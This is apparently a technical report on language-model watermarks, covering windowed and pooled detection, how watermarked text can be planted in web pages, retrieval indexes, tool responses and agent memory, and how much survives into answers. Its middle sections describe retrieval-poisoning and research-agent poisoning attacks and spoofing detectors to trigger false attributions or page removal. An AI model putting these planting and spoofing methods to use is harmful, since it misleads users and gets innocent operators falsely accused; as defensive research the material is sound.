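Whole-document tests often miss a small marked passage because the unmarked text around it lowers the z-score. In *WaterSeeker*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) inserted passages of 100 to 400 marked tokens into Wikipedia texts of 10,000 tokens, and whole-text tests missed at least 98% of them. If γ = 0.5 and 75% of the passage is green, 400 marked tokens in a 10,000-token document give an expected z of only 2, compared with 10 when the passage is scored alone.

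An operator can find such passages by scoring parts of the document separately. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' WinMax test tries every possible starting and ending point and keeps the highest z. In their experiments, it clearly beat the ordinary test only when 10% of the text was marked. In the much longer documents that Pan and colleagues used, WinMax missed 19% of the green-list passages and 28% of the Gumbel-max passages from a Llama model, and it took 27 minutes per document for the green-list mark. Pan and colleagues' method, WaterSeeker, first looks for a region with unusually high average scores, then tries different boundaries only around it. WaterSeeker missed 21% and 30% of the same two groups and took less than two seconds per document.

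The same search makes planting easier, because the text around a planted passage no longer dilutes its score. A 157-token passage that barely brings a 1,000-token document to z = 4 scores about z = 10 in a window that contains only that passage.

A detector that searches many windows of text needs a higher threshold, because the best window can score high by chance. When Pan and colleagues ran WaterSeeker on 10,000 simulated unmarked documents, with the false-positive rate set to one in a million for each window, it flagged about one document in 200.

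Correcting for the number of windows tested removes only part of the planter's advantage. A 1,000-token text contains about 500,000 windows. To keep the overall false-positive rate at three in 100,000, a cautious operator could divide that rate by the number of windows and flag the text only if its best window has a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. A passage with 60% green tokens reaches this threshold at about 80 tokens by an exact binomial calculation, roughly half the 157 required by the whole-text test. In a 10,000-token document, the passage must be about 95 tokens long, compared with 495 for the whole-text test. A planter facing a windowed detector therefore needs only slightly more text for a long document than for a short one.

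TextSeal's detector searches fewer windows. Sander and colleagues use windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, and move each by half its length, so a 12,000-token document has about 960 windows to test instead of all 72 million possible ones. When they placed a block of 400 marked tokens in human text, the whole-text test missed it (at a p-value threshold of 0.01) in documents longer than about 4,000 tokens. The window search still gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000 at 12,000 tokens. In 8,000-token documents, it also found the mark when the 400 tokens were split into three separate pieces, but not when they were split into five of about 80 tokens each. The mark was evidently weaker than in the 60% example, where one passage of about 80 tokens would be enough.

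Windows work well only because the copied tokens are adjacent. If an answer copies scattered phrases from a planted page, the whole-text test may be more sensitive. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies Gumbel-max text in which marked tokens survive at scattered positions. In the simplest case, where the model's freedom of choice doesn't change with the length of the text, reliable detection requires the number of marked tokens to grow faster than √N. Fewer are enough if the model can often choose among many rare words, because a rare word with a high key number is strong evidence by itself.

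Identifying which tokens are watermarked is harder than detecting that some are. Blanchet and colleagues prove this for methods that judge each token by its own score. Under some conditions, such a method can identify a few watermarked tokens with hardly any mistakes, but it cannot separate all the watermarked tokens from all the unmarked ones under any of the conditions they study. An operator who wants to remove only the planted part of a page can therefore expect to be unsure exactly where it starts and ends, although a continuous passage is easier to locate than scattered words.

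The difference matters for filters that drop watermarked web pages. If a search engine tests a 10,000-token page as a whole, an attacker must place almost 500 marked tokens in the page's comments to get it removed. If the engine tests windows of text and drops the page when any window is positive, one comment of about 95 tokens is enough. Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, warn that a detector which relies only on WinMax is "highly susceptible to spoofing attacks" by inserted segments. They recommend calculating the whole-text score as well. The second score helps if the operator compares the two, because a high window score with an ordinary whole-text score suggests a pasted passage. It gives no protection if the operator flags the page when either score is high.

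### Pooling many outputs

A detector can also test several texts together. A university might test all of a student's essays this way, or a company might test thousands of answers from a rival's product to see whether the product runs on the company's model. In such a pooled test, the detector adds up the green tokens in all the texts, and N in the formula is their combined length.

A set of 100 answers of 400 tokens each contains 40,000 tokens. With γ = 0.25 again, about 10,000 of them would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(40,000 × 0.1875), or about 87. A z-score of 4 therefore takes only 346 extra green tokens, which raises the green rate from 25% to about 25.9%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use an equivalent formula when arguing that paraphrasing rarely removes a watermark completely. If tokens are green more often than chance by a relative amount ε, the detector needs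 about z²(1 − γ)/(ε²γ) tokens. Here ε is 0.035, which again gives about 40,000 tokens.

If 60% of the copied tokens are green, it takes about 990 of them, or 2.5% of the pool, to produce 346 extra green tokens. The pooled score is the same whether those tokens are spread evenly across the answers, about ten in each, or concentrated in ten of the hundred answers, with 99 in each. An even spread would give each answer an expected z of only 0.4. WARD, a method for checking whether a retrieval system uses someone's documents, deliberately pools answers because pooling is sensitive to small amounts of copied text.

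A product that copies marked text at a steady rate will eventually fail a pooled test, because the amount of copied text grows in proportion to the total number of tokens, N, while the amount needed to fail grows only with √N. If copied tokens make up 1% of its output, the expected score reaches 4 after about 245,000 tokens, or about 600 answers of 400 tokens each. At 0.1%, reaching 4 takes about 61,000 answers, which a popular search assistant could write in a day. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 multiplies the number of answers needed by only 2.25.

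These figures assume that the copied passages differ from one another, since ten quotations of the same 99 tokens are not ten independent pieces of evidence. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) reports a million tests on unmarked Wikipedia texts, which produced many more false positives than the z-scores implied. One unmarked text had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because its layout was repetitive. For schemes that use a hash window, using an exact binomial test and counting each combination of hash window and token only once brought the false positive rate back to its nominal level.

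In a pooled test, the operator has to remove such repeats across all the texts as well as within each one. Sander and colleagues do this when they pool a model's predictions to test whether it was trained on marked text. In the example, this would reduce ten quotations of one passage to one, and the pooled z would drop from 4 to 0.4. A planter would then need about ten different passages, or one long page from which different answers quote different parts.

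Anyone who tests a whole account, site or product should therefore look at the green rate as well as the p-value. If a watermarked model had written all 100 answers at 60% green, the pooled rate would be near 60%, and a typical answer would have a z-score of 16 on its own. A pooled rate of 25.9% can't come from a product that runs entirely on that model, however small the p-value is. It could come from an account whose owner sometimes pastes in web text, a site with a few marked comments, or a product that quotes its search results. It could also come from a model trained on marked text, so a pooled test of a rival's product may not distinguish quotation from training.

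Testing the texts separately avoids much of this ambiguity. Each 400-token answer then needs 99 copied tokens to reach z = 4, and the operator should expect only about 0.3 accidental positives among 10,000 unmarked answers. But the operator will miss a faint mark spread evenly over all the answers.

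## How does planted text reach a model through web pages, indexes and tool responses?

A model can copy from a planted page only if software has found the page, selected the part with the planted text and put it into the model's context. Researchers have measured how hard this is, nearly always out of concern about planted falsehoods. Their results apply only partly to watermarked text, because someone who plants it doesn't need to change what an answer says but does need the model to repeat a fairly long passage.

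### From the page to the context

Suppose a company's document index includes the local-history page about the old bridge. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has downloaded the page, and the system has split it into chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that chunks about similar things get similar lists. When someone asks about the bridge, the system converts the question into numbers too and retrieves the k chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each retrieved chunk and keeps only the best few for the context.

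Chunk size limits how much marked text reaches the model in one piece. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters. The largest holds about 85 English words, or 110 tokens. A 400-token answer needs about 99 copied tokens to reach z = 4 if 60% of the copied tokens are green, so the model would have to repeat nearly the whole 512-character chunk. With 128-character chunks, the system would have to retrieve at least four pieces of the planted passage, and the model would have to copy them all.

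A search assistant on the open web uses a search engine's index instead. The model writes queries, and the engine returns a list of pages, often with only a short snippet from each. The assistant may then open some pages in full.

### Planting text in an index

The first attacks of this kind tailored the planted text to the retriever. According to *RevPRAG* (2024), Zhong and colleagues (2023) changed individual tokens to make their texts more similar to a set of training questions. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false texts per target question to a database of millions of texts, and the model gave the answer they wanted 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks.

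Current retrievers remain vulnerable to planted text. *TROPT* (2026) describes a test in which ten passages planted in a collection of eight million reached the top results for 72–76% of the queries on one topic, Harry Potter. This included tests with a proprietary embedding model that the researchers could use only through its public interface. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports large differences in attack success between retrievers and between datasets, counting an attack as successful if a planted document appears in the top 20 results.

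Chunking and reranking stop many of these attacks. In Nie and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, PoisonedRAG's method got GPT-4o to give the false answer 88% of the time when the system had only a retriever, but 13% of the time when it also used chunking and reranking. Chunking scattered the features that made the document look relevant. With 128-character chunks, the best-matching chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document had only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. The reranker then scored passages higher if they read naturally and answered the question on their own.

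Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for the full pipeline. GPT-4o drafted a neutral, encyclopedic passage, and an optimiser replaced tokens until each chunk suited both the retriever and the reranker. The attack succeeded 92% of the time, but only 56% when they left the reranker out of the optimisation.

Someone planting watermarked text can't freely use such an optimiser, because each token it replaces weakens the watermark. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence about passages that must stay as the watermarked model wrote them. But these passages read naturally and can answer the question directly, and the reranker gave higher scores to text with those qualities.

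Planted text may also benefit from a bias in the retrievers. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which embedding-based retrievers ranked passages written by language models above human-written passages with the same meaning. One proposed cause is that machine-written text is more predictable. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the preference to training data in which superficial features of a text happen to correlate with relevance. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) finds no consistent preference of this kind in keyword search.

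### Web search and research agents

Most text planted on the open web probably fails to reach a model because search engines don't return the page it is on. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The search engines returned an average of between 5 (DeepSeek) and 14 (ChatGPT) pages per query. Because the models often send several queries, one user prompt brought in 14 to 43 pages. The planter has to get a page into these results without seeing the queries.

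The site where text is planted also affects which models it can reach. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's, so a passage in a Reddit comment could reach those two models but not Claude.

Adding text to a page that already ranks well is easier than getting a new page to rank. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report with sources. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics and found that the agents kept retrieving the same publicly editable pages. For each topic, they picked the page that an agent retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the retrieved copy, so they posted nothing on the real web.

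The agents retrieved the chosen page in 57–76% of runs, and 22–37% of all reports named the invented product. One agent, Co-STORM, cited the altered page every time the page reached it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting the page retrieved.

These rates favour the attacker because the researchers chose each page after watching the agents search, and their software attached the text to every copy. A real comment might never enter the search index, or moderators might delete it. On two topics, both about dietary supplements, hardly any editable pages recurred. In a later test with 460 more varied supplement questions, the agent received the planted text in 21.5% of runs.

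Short planted text has little effect on a watermark detector. Thirteen words are about 17 tokens, and copying all of them into a 400-token answer would add only about 0.7 to the expected z-score. An agent that reads only snippets, which were about 25 words long in this study, can hardly pick up a detectable watermark from one page. The three agents got only snippets from Reddit by default because Reddit blocks simple download requests.

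Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of three pages per topic. At least one of those pages came up in 36–76% of runs, and 18–31% of reports named the invented product. Co-STORM's reports averaged 547 words. If the planted text were 60% green, Co-STORM would have to copy about 100 of the 130 words for a report of that length to reach z = 4, whereas the study's attack succeeded if the report just named the product.

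A page's position in the search results also matters, at least for false claims. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, saved ten search results for each of 225 products, most of them in Chinese, and replaced the real brand in some of them with an invented one. The two most vulnerable models recommended the fake brand in 27% of cases when they altered only the first result, and in 1–4% when they altered only a single lower result. More than half of the first results were pages that anyone with an account can write on, about twice the share among second results.

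A fake brand on one page competes with real brands on nine others. An accurate passage about a bridge doesn't face that competition, so a model might use it more readily even if it ranks lower. The model might just as easily restate the fact in its own words.

| Study | What the system searched | Planted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | Millions of texts | Five texts per question | False answer in 90% of cases |
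| *TROPT* | Eight million passages | Ten passages | Among the top results for 72–76% of queries on one topic |
| Nie and colleagues | Natural Questions, with chunking and reranking | Documents optimised for the full pipeline | False answer in 92% of cases with GPT-4o |
| Zhang and colleagues, snippets | Google results | 13 words on one page | Retrieved in 57–76% of runs; named in 22–37% of reports |
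| Zhang and colleagues, full threads | Google results | 130 words on each of three pages | Retrieved in 36–76% of runs; named in 18–31% of reports |
| Luo and Chen | Ten saved results per product | One altered page | Fake brand in up to 27% of cases from first place, 1–4% from lower places |

Someone investigating a false attribution may not find the planted page among the sources an answer cites. Amani and colleagues checked which pages supported each claim in the answers. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer didn't cite. Grok cited less than 2% of the pages it received. In such cases, the journalist's editor would need the assistant's search log as well as its list of links.

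### Why filters may let accurate text through

Most defences look for signs of manipulation that a truthful, well-written passage doesn't have. Nie and colleagues tested four of them against their attack on GPT-4o, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 92% to between 69% and 84%. Of these four, TrustRAG looks for conflicts between documents, and AstuteRAG combines the documents with information from the model's training. If the planted history of the bridge is correct, it doesn't conflict with the other documents or with that information.

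Cautious models offer the same kind of protection. In *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer when it received poisoned evidence, so it rarely gave the false answers. A planted passage that is correct would not trigger this caution.

Luo and Chen tested filters that compare a recommendation with the model's prior knowledge or with the other pages. These filters stopped fake brands but also suppressed 52–79% of legitimate recommendations. When told to be sceptical, the commercial models recommended the fake brand more often, by 24 percentage points on average. Ranking the pages by credibility helped every model but removed only a sixth of the fakes.

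Other defences work before the model reads anything. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) evaluates two of them on collections of 57,638 and about 2.7 million documents, and counts an attack as successful if the retriever returns even one planted text. That measure suits watermarked text better than counting false answers does. But the planted texts in those tests contained tokens chosen to fool the retriever, which are absent from a passage that ranks well because it answers the question. *ProGRank* (2026) describes a related defence that adjusts the ranking scores without changing the passages.

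Filtering out garbled text works no better. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted snippets were slightly more fluent than genuine user comments, so a filter that removed the least fluent text would have removed more of the genuine comments. Excluding eight large sites with user-written content did stop their attack. It cut the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2 and lowered the quality ratings of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the ratings may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Someone who planted text on their own website could still get through, because the watermark is what distinguishes the page and the search engine can't test for it without the key.

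### Tool responses

Text planted in a tool response can reach a model without competing for search rankings. If an agent requests a document from a contract database, the reply goes straight into the agent's context, so the planter only has to supply all or part of that reply.

Whoever runs a tool controls everything it returns and could add a watermarked paragraph to each response, but this would reach only the agents that use the tool. Many tools also return text written by outsiders. An email tool returns whatever strangers have sent, and a tool that opens a software project returns comments from anyone who has contributed to it.

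How much of the watermark survives depends on how the agent uses the tool response. Most of it remains in a long quotation but is lost if the agent summarizes the text in new words. Saving a report with an ordinary file command makes an exact copy, because no model rewrites the text. Program code generally carries little watermark, but Anthropic notes that comments can carry it. An agent that copies a well-documented function into a new program may therefore carry over the watermark mainly in the comments.

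Some agents also store text and read it again much later. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, traces an instruction from an email that an agent saved during its first session. The memory system, Letta, was still supplying it to the model before session 20. In another example, a search of the agent's memory returned a harmless fact, and the system then added the stored episode linked to that fact, which contained the planted text. These experiments used planted instructions, but a system that saves text word for word would also preserve a watermarked passage. Saving summaries instead would weaken the watermark.

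A tool response can also be another agent's output. A coordinating agent may give part of a task to a helper that runs on a different company's model. If the helper is a Claude model and the coordinator isn't, the helper's report will be watermarked, and any long passage the coordinator copies from it can make the final document test positive. The positive result is partly right, since Claude did contribute, and it misleads only if someone concludes that Claude wrote the whole document or that the coordinator is a Claude model.

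Published articles can connect models less directly. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had a model answer a question, expand the answer into an article and read that article as a source in the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. A single article by the model could start the process, because the model cited its own writing more often than other sources, including other AI-generated ones.

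This preference doesn't help a planter much, because a false attribution requires a different model to copy the text, and Druck and Smith tested each model on its own writing. They cite a simulation by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which the output of different models became more alike when they shared one database, but similar answers can use different words.

### Marked text that nobody planted

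Search assistants already read some text written by language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, which detects AI text by its style. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated.

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated depend on what researchers count. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10–15% of pages have a machine-readable date, according to Pew Research Center's account of the method, so the higher figure doesn't represent all new pages. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is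 making the internet more uniform* reports a similar result from another study, in which about 35% of new websites in mid-2025 were at least partly AI-generated. For new articles and list-style pages alone, the marketing firm Graphite puts the share at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

The share of watermarked text must be much smaller than any of these figures. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, as Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes, but Anthropic and OpenAI began only after the July sample. Pangram and similar programs can't detect watermarks. The watermarked share will probably grow quickly, since around 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking.

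Some watermarked text will start as a person's own draft. Axios notes that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their drafts could put an AI signature on them. Light proofreading leaves little of the watermark, but in a translation Claude chooses every word, so a press release it translates from French into English is watermarked throughout. Press releases are written to be copied. If a local paper prints three paragraphs of this one and a search assistant quotes them, the assistant's answer may test positive even though nobody meant to plant a watermark.

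## How much of a watermark survives from a retrieved document into the answer?

Transfer occurs when a watermark signal in a model's context carries over into the model's output. The amount that carries over ranges from almost none in a thorough rewrite to nearly all in an unbroken quotation, and most answers fall in between. The best measurements come from studies of data protection, in which the owner of a document collection watermarks it to find out whether someone else's retrieval system is using it. These owners choose their marks and questions to get as much transfer as possible, so their results are probably near the upper end of what a planted passage could achieve.

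### Why only copied sequences carry the mark

As with any pasted text, each copied run loses the watermark scores of its first h tokens, where h is the length of the hash window, so a run of h tokens or fewer carries no watermark signal.

An example in *Knowledge-Infused Multi-Bit Watermarking for RAG Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a watermark can remain. A retrieval system answers a question about a watermarked medical passage, which describes how two patients received an antibiotic through a drain. From the part of the passage that gives the dose, the answer repeats two six-word runs, "gentamicin in 30 cc of solution" and "the drain three times daily for", as well as "80 mg". If each word counts as one token, 11 scores survive with a one-token window, 8 with a two-token window and 4 with a four-token window.

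Those last four belong to the words "of", "solution", "daily" and "for". The model that wrote the passage had hardly any choice about these words, so they contain almost no signal. This is likely to happen often, because a model that rewrites a text has to keep the names, quantities and technical terms, where the mark is weakest, but can change the rest, which carries most of the signal.

The watermark does not carry over where the answer's wording departs from the document's. The key makes one set of tokens green after "the old" and an unrelated set green after "a medieval". A model that has read marked text about the old bridge therefore can't predict which words would be green in its own sentences, and the green share among the words it chooses falls back to γ. A few retrieved paragraphs contain far too little text for the model to learn the pattern as a forger does.

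### The WARD experiments

Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed measurements. In their method, WARD, the owner has a language model paraphrase every document with a private watermark key before publishing it. To test a suspect system, the owner asks it one open question about each document, pools the answers, counts each repeated sequence only once and calculates a single p-value.

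The researchers needed documents whose contents could not be in any model's training data, so they started from news-like articles about invented people and events. GPT-4o extracted five key facts and ten minor ones from each article. Four different models then each wrote a new article of 500 to 1,000 words that contained all the key facts and two of the minor ones, with invented quotations optional. In the resulting dataset, FARAD, each group of four articles covers the same story in different words.

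They used it to build two kinds of index. The easy one held 800 articles, each on a different subject, and the hard one held 3,000, with three on each of 1,000 subjects. In both, 200 articles belonged to the owner. For every question, the system put three articles into the model's context, always including the marked one if the index contained it. In the hard setting, the other two were unwatermarked articles about the same story.

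The watermark was a green-list scheme with γ = 0.25, a hash window of two tokens and δ = 3.5. This δ makes the watermark strong. If a green word and a red word would otherwise be equally likely, the model picks the green one 97% of the time, compared with 88% at the δ of 2 in the earlier example.

The researchers put the questions to GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, each with two system prompts. The plain prompt asked for a detailed answer based on the documents. The other told the model never to repeat the documents verbatim, to avoid close paraphrase, and to refuse questions about what was in its context. They ran every combination of model, prompt and index five times with the owner's articles in the index and five times without.

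At a threshold of z = 4, WARD gave the right answer in all 120 runs. In the hard setting, it needed at most 80 questions for any model or prompt. It was also right in every run with a real search component, after 40 questions in the easy setting and 80 in the hard one. The search component found the right article for 93.6% of the questions. Putting ten articles in the context instead of three did not change Claude 3 Haiku's results.

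These perfect scores depend on pooling. Jovanović and colleagues report p-values for the pooled answers, which correspond to z-scores between 6 and more than 38. Dividing these z-scores by √200 gives the average z-score of a single answer, if the answers are about equally long and rarely repeat each other.

| Average z of one answer | Easy, plain prompt | Easy, copying forbidden | Hard, plain prompt | Hard, copying forbidden |
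|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.4–2.6 | 2.1–2.5 | 1.1–1.3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2–1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | above 2.7 | 1.8–2.0 | 1.5–1.7 | 0.5–0.7 |

The ranges cover the five runs. Llama's p-values in the first column were too small for the software to represent, so only a lower limit is available.

Apart from that open-ended entry, no average comes near 4. The answers were 400 to 500 tokens long. If 60% of the copied tokens were green, an average of 0.45 means that about a dozen tokens in a 450-token answer kept their scores, and an average of 2.5 means that about 65 did. Individual answers' scores vary around the average, so roughly one answer in 15 would exceed 4 when the average is 2.5, and one in several thousand when it is 0.45. At the looser 1% threshold of 2.33, an operator would flag more than half of the answers when the average is 2.5 and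 about 3% when it is 0.45.

The prompt against copying weakened the watermark but did not remove it. Claude's answers in the easy setting hardly changed, while Llama's in the hard setting lost about two-thirds of their signal. The number of competing sources usually had a larger effect. When two unwatermarked articles covered the same story, the model could take its wording from them, and the average z-score dropped by at least 40% for every model. A planted page's watermark should therefore transfer best when the page is the only detailed source on its subject, as a local-history page about a minor bridge might be.

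### Window length and strength of the mark

Jovanović and colleagues also tried a stricter defence, which stops the model from writing any sequence of ten tokens that appears in the retrieved documents. WARD still reached full accuracy with Llama after 60 questions. This is consistent with the mechanism, because the model can still copy runs of up to nine tokens. A run of nine gives seven scores with a two-token window and would give five with a four-token window.

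The researchers chose the short window deliberately. A short window makes a watermark easier to steal by sending a model many requests, so commercial providers have reason to avoid one. The risk is smaller for a data owner, who doesn't offer the public a watermarked model to query. When the researchers lengthened the window to four tokens, WARD's accuracy with Llama stayed at 100% in the easy setting but fell to 80% in the hard one. Longer windows therefore make a watermark both harder to forge and less likely to carry over when a model paraphrases the text.

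To estimate how much of the watermark survives, suppose a 400-token answer follows a planted passage from beginning to end, but the language model keeps each token independently with probability s and replaces the rest. A token's score survives only if the token and all h tokens in its window are kept, which happens with probability s^(h+1). The z-scores below assume that 60% of the planted passage's tokens are green, with γ = 0.25.

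| Tokens kept | Scores that survive, h = 2 | Scores that survive, h = 4 | Expected z, h = 2 | Expected z, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| 75% | 42% | 24% | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Real rewriting is less evenly spread than the table assumes. A model may leave one phrase alone and completely rewrite the next, so more scores survive than the table suggests for the same share of kept words. The table also assumes that the whole answer comes from the planted passage, so it overstates the watermark's strength in answers that also draw on other text.

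Transfer also depends on the watermark's strength, δ. In WARD, values between 2.5 and 4.5 worked best, because too little of a weaker mark reached the answers, and a stronger one lowered the quality of the documents, which also reduced transfer. A data owner can accept slightly odd wording in a document, and GPT-4o rated the marked articles only slightly below the originals, at 0.898 against 0.903. A company that marks every answer its customers read has more reason to avoid it, and many providers have chosen schemes that leave the average word probabilities unchanged.

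### When the question itself is marked

WARD reports an unintended effect very similar to the attack. False positives rose drastically when Jovanović and colleagues used watermarked questions, or questions based on the watermarked versions of the documents. The test then flagged systems that didn't have the owner's documents as using them. Models probably repeated phrases from the questions in their answers, so marked words reached the output without being in the index. The paper gives no rate for these errors, but they show that marked text in a model's context can cause a false attribution.

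WARD's p-value supports its conclusion only if the owner's documents are the sole source of marked text. An owner can nearly ensure this by keeping the key private and asking unmarked questions. Even then, a third party could quote several of the marked articles on a public website, and the test might flag a system that had read only that website.

The condition can't be met for a commercial watermark, because customers publish marked answers wherever they like and users can paste marked text into a question. If someone asks a rival company's model to comment on a long report that Claude wrote, and the model quotes it at length, the comment may carry Claude's mark even though the model retrieved nothing.

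### Weaker transfer in later experiments

In *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add a small number of made-up documents, called canaries, to a collection so that they can detect systems that use it. The owner's documents stay unchanged. A watermarked model writes each canary about invented entities, matching the topic, style and length of a real document in the collection. Because nothing else in the index mentions those entities, a question about them almost always retrieves the canary. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, every question did. With 12 questions, the pooled test detected every system that used the collection, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

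That is far fewer than WARD's 80 questions, but part of the difference comes from the watermark. Liu and colleagues use a scheme by Zhao and colleagues that has one fixed green list and no hash window. A green word is green wherever it appears, so an answer can reorder all the document's words and still keep some of the mark. The result is therefore a poor guide to schemes with a hash window, such as the one on Claude's output.

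*SENTINELRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reran both methods with newer components. The default answering model was GPT-5-mini, which received five retrieved documents in its context. WARD's pooled z-score was 3.40 on the medical collection and 3.99 on a financial one. Both scores count as detections at the 1% level used in the paper, but neither would pass a threshold of 4. The canary method scored between 0.85 and 5.93 on four collections and missed the 1% level on one of them.

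WARD's pooled scores in the original experiments started at about 6 and were often above 15, with the same window length and δ. The drop can't be attributed to the newer model alone, because Kwok and colleagues also used real documents instead of invented stories and retrieved them differently. Shorter answers or fewer questions would also lower a pooled score. But their test most resembles a current system, and its whole pool of answers barely reached the score that an operator might require from a single text.

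The signal vanished when another model, Qwen-3-8B, paraphrased the documents before the answering model read them. WARD's z-scores fell to −0.44 and −0.27, which is what unmarked text would produce. Translating the documents into Chinese and back gave z-scores of 0.46 and 0.81. Jovanović and colleagues had suggested this kind of rewriting as a defence but had not tested it, and they thought it too expensive for most operators, who would have to paraphrase everything they collect. But many systems condense their sources for other reasons. An assistant that summarises each page before writing its answer rewrites the planted text twice, and one that answers in a different language from the page can carry over hardly any of the original tokens.

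At first, experiments by Yang and colleagues seem to show more of the watermark surviving. Their method, KMW, adds about 600 new passages to a collection, each stating a relationship that a model has inferred from the existing documents. The wording of these passages carries a hidden 24-bit message. To read it, the owner asks about 1,800 questions and counts each token in the answers as a vote on one of the bits. The owner recovered the whole message from each of the three answering models. Prompting the models not to copy verbatim made almost no difference, and paraphrasing the retrieved texts with GPT-4.1 reduced the share of correct bits by only 5–10%.

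Yet even a very weak signal can do well on this measure. If the answers average 100 tokens, each bit receives about 7,500 votes. If those votes are independent and each is right just 51% of the time, the majority would be right 96% of the time. The scheme hashes only the previous token and a label for the passage, so a token keeps its score if the answer copies it along with the token before it. The owner also has a model write questions whose answers should stay as close as possible to the marked wording.

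Even with these advantages, some ordinary settings badly damaged the watermark. The share of correct bits fell to 83% when the system summarised three retrieved texts before answering, and to 66% when a prompt asked for a friendly explanation with analogies and little jargon. Guessing would give about 50%. Cutting the message to 16 bits, with one bit per passage, raised the two shares to 93% and 87%. Many commercial assistants have their own style, so the result for the friendly explanation may be a better guide to them than the result for the prompt that only forbids copying.

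### Marks in facts and meaning

Because rewording removes so much of a token-level mark, several groups now mark the content of a document instead. Kwok and colleagues add 50 short texts to a document collection about things that don't exist, such as a drug called Xylophine-9. The collection's owner later asks a suspect system what the drug treats, and a second model checks whether the answer agrees with the invented text. In some collections, paraphrasing the documents hardly affects this test. On the medical one, correct answers fell from 47 to 45 out of 50. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, they fell from 39 to 26. That was still overwhelming evidence, because systems without the documents gave a matching answer at most 1% of the time.

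Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Who Stole Your Data?*. They add distinctive pieces of knowledge to a document and then impose a statistical pattern on its tokens, so that the knowledge can survive if a model's rewriting destroys the pattern. Their system writes questions that are likely to retrieve marked documents and combines the evidence from many answers. For their experiments, they had four models each retell 3,000 source documents in styles drawn from a pool of 100 invented authors, which produced 12,000 articles. Like FARAD's hard setting, this collection tests whether a method still works when several sources contain the same facts.

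The newest design, DirBucket, marks documents by paraphrasing them and does not depend on invented facts. The owner rewords each document so that its embedding, the list of numbers that retrieval systems compare, shifts slightly in a secret direction. The embedding of an answer with the same meaning tends to shift the same way. *Rent-a-RAG* (Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method detected unlicensed use within 23 answers in every audit on the paper's main benchmark, and that the mark survived attempts to reword the answers afterwards.

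These methods identify a document collection, whereas the watermarks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral are meant to identify a model's writing, so the methods' success doesn't make planted Claude text more dangerous. It does confirm that rewording destroys much of a token-level mark, since people with every incentive to preserve such a mark have put it somewhere other than the choice of tokens.

Watermarks made of invented facts would also be very easy to replay. If anyone repeated the claim about Xylophine-9 on a public web page, in any words, other systems could pass it on, and the owner would then accuse their operators of using the collection. An attacker would have to know which facts were invented, but could learn this from a leaked list or a published court filing.

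### What this means for one answer and for many

None of these studies planted text from a commercial model and then ran that company's detector on another system's answer. The data owners' results can't be applied to that case without adjustment. Raschka gives a window of four words for Claude, twice as long as WARD's, while Anthropic says only that the key works with "a few words that come before". The signal in each token is probably weaker too.

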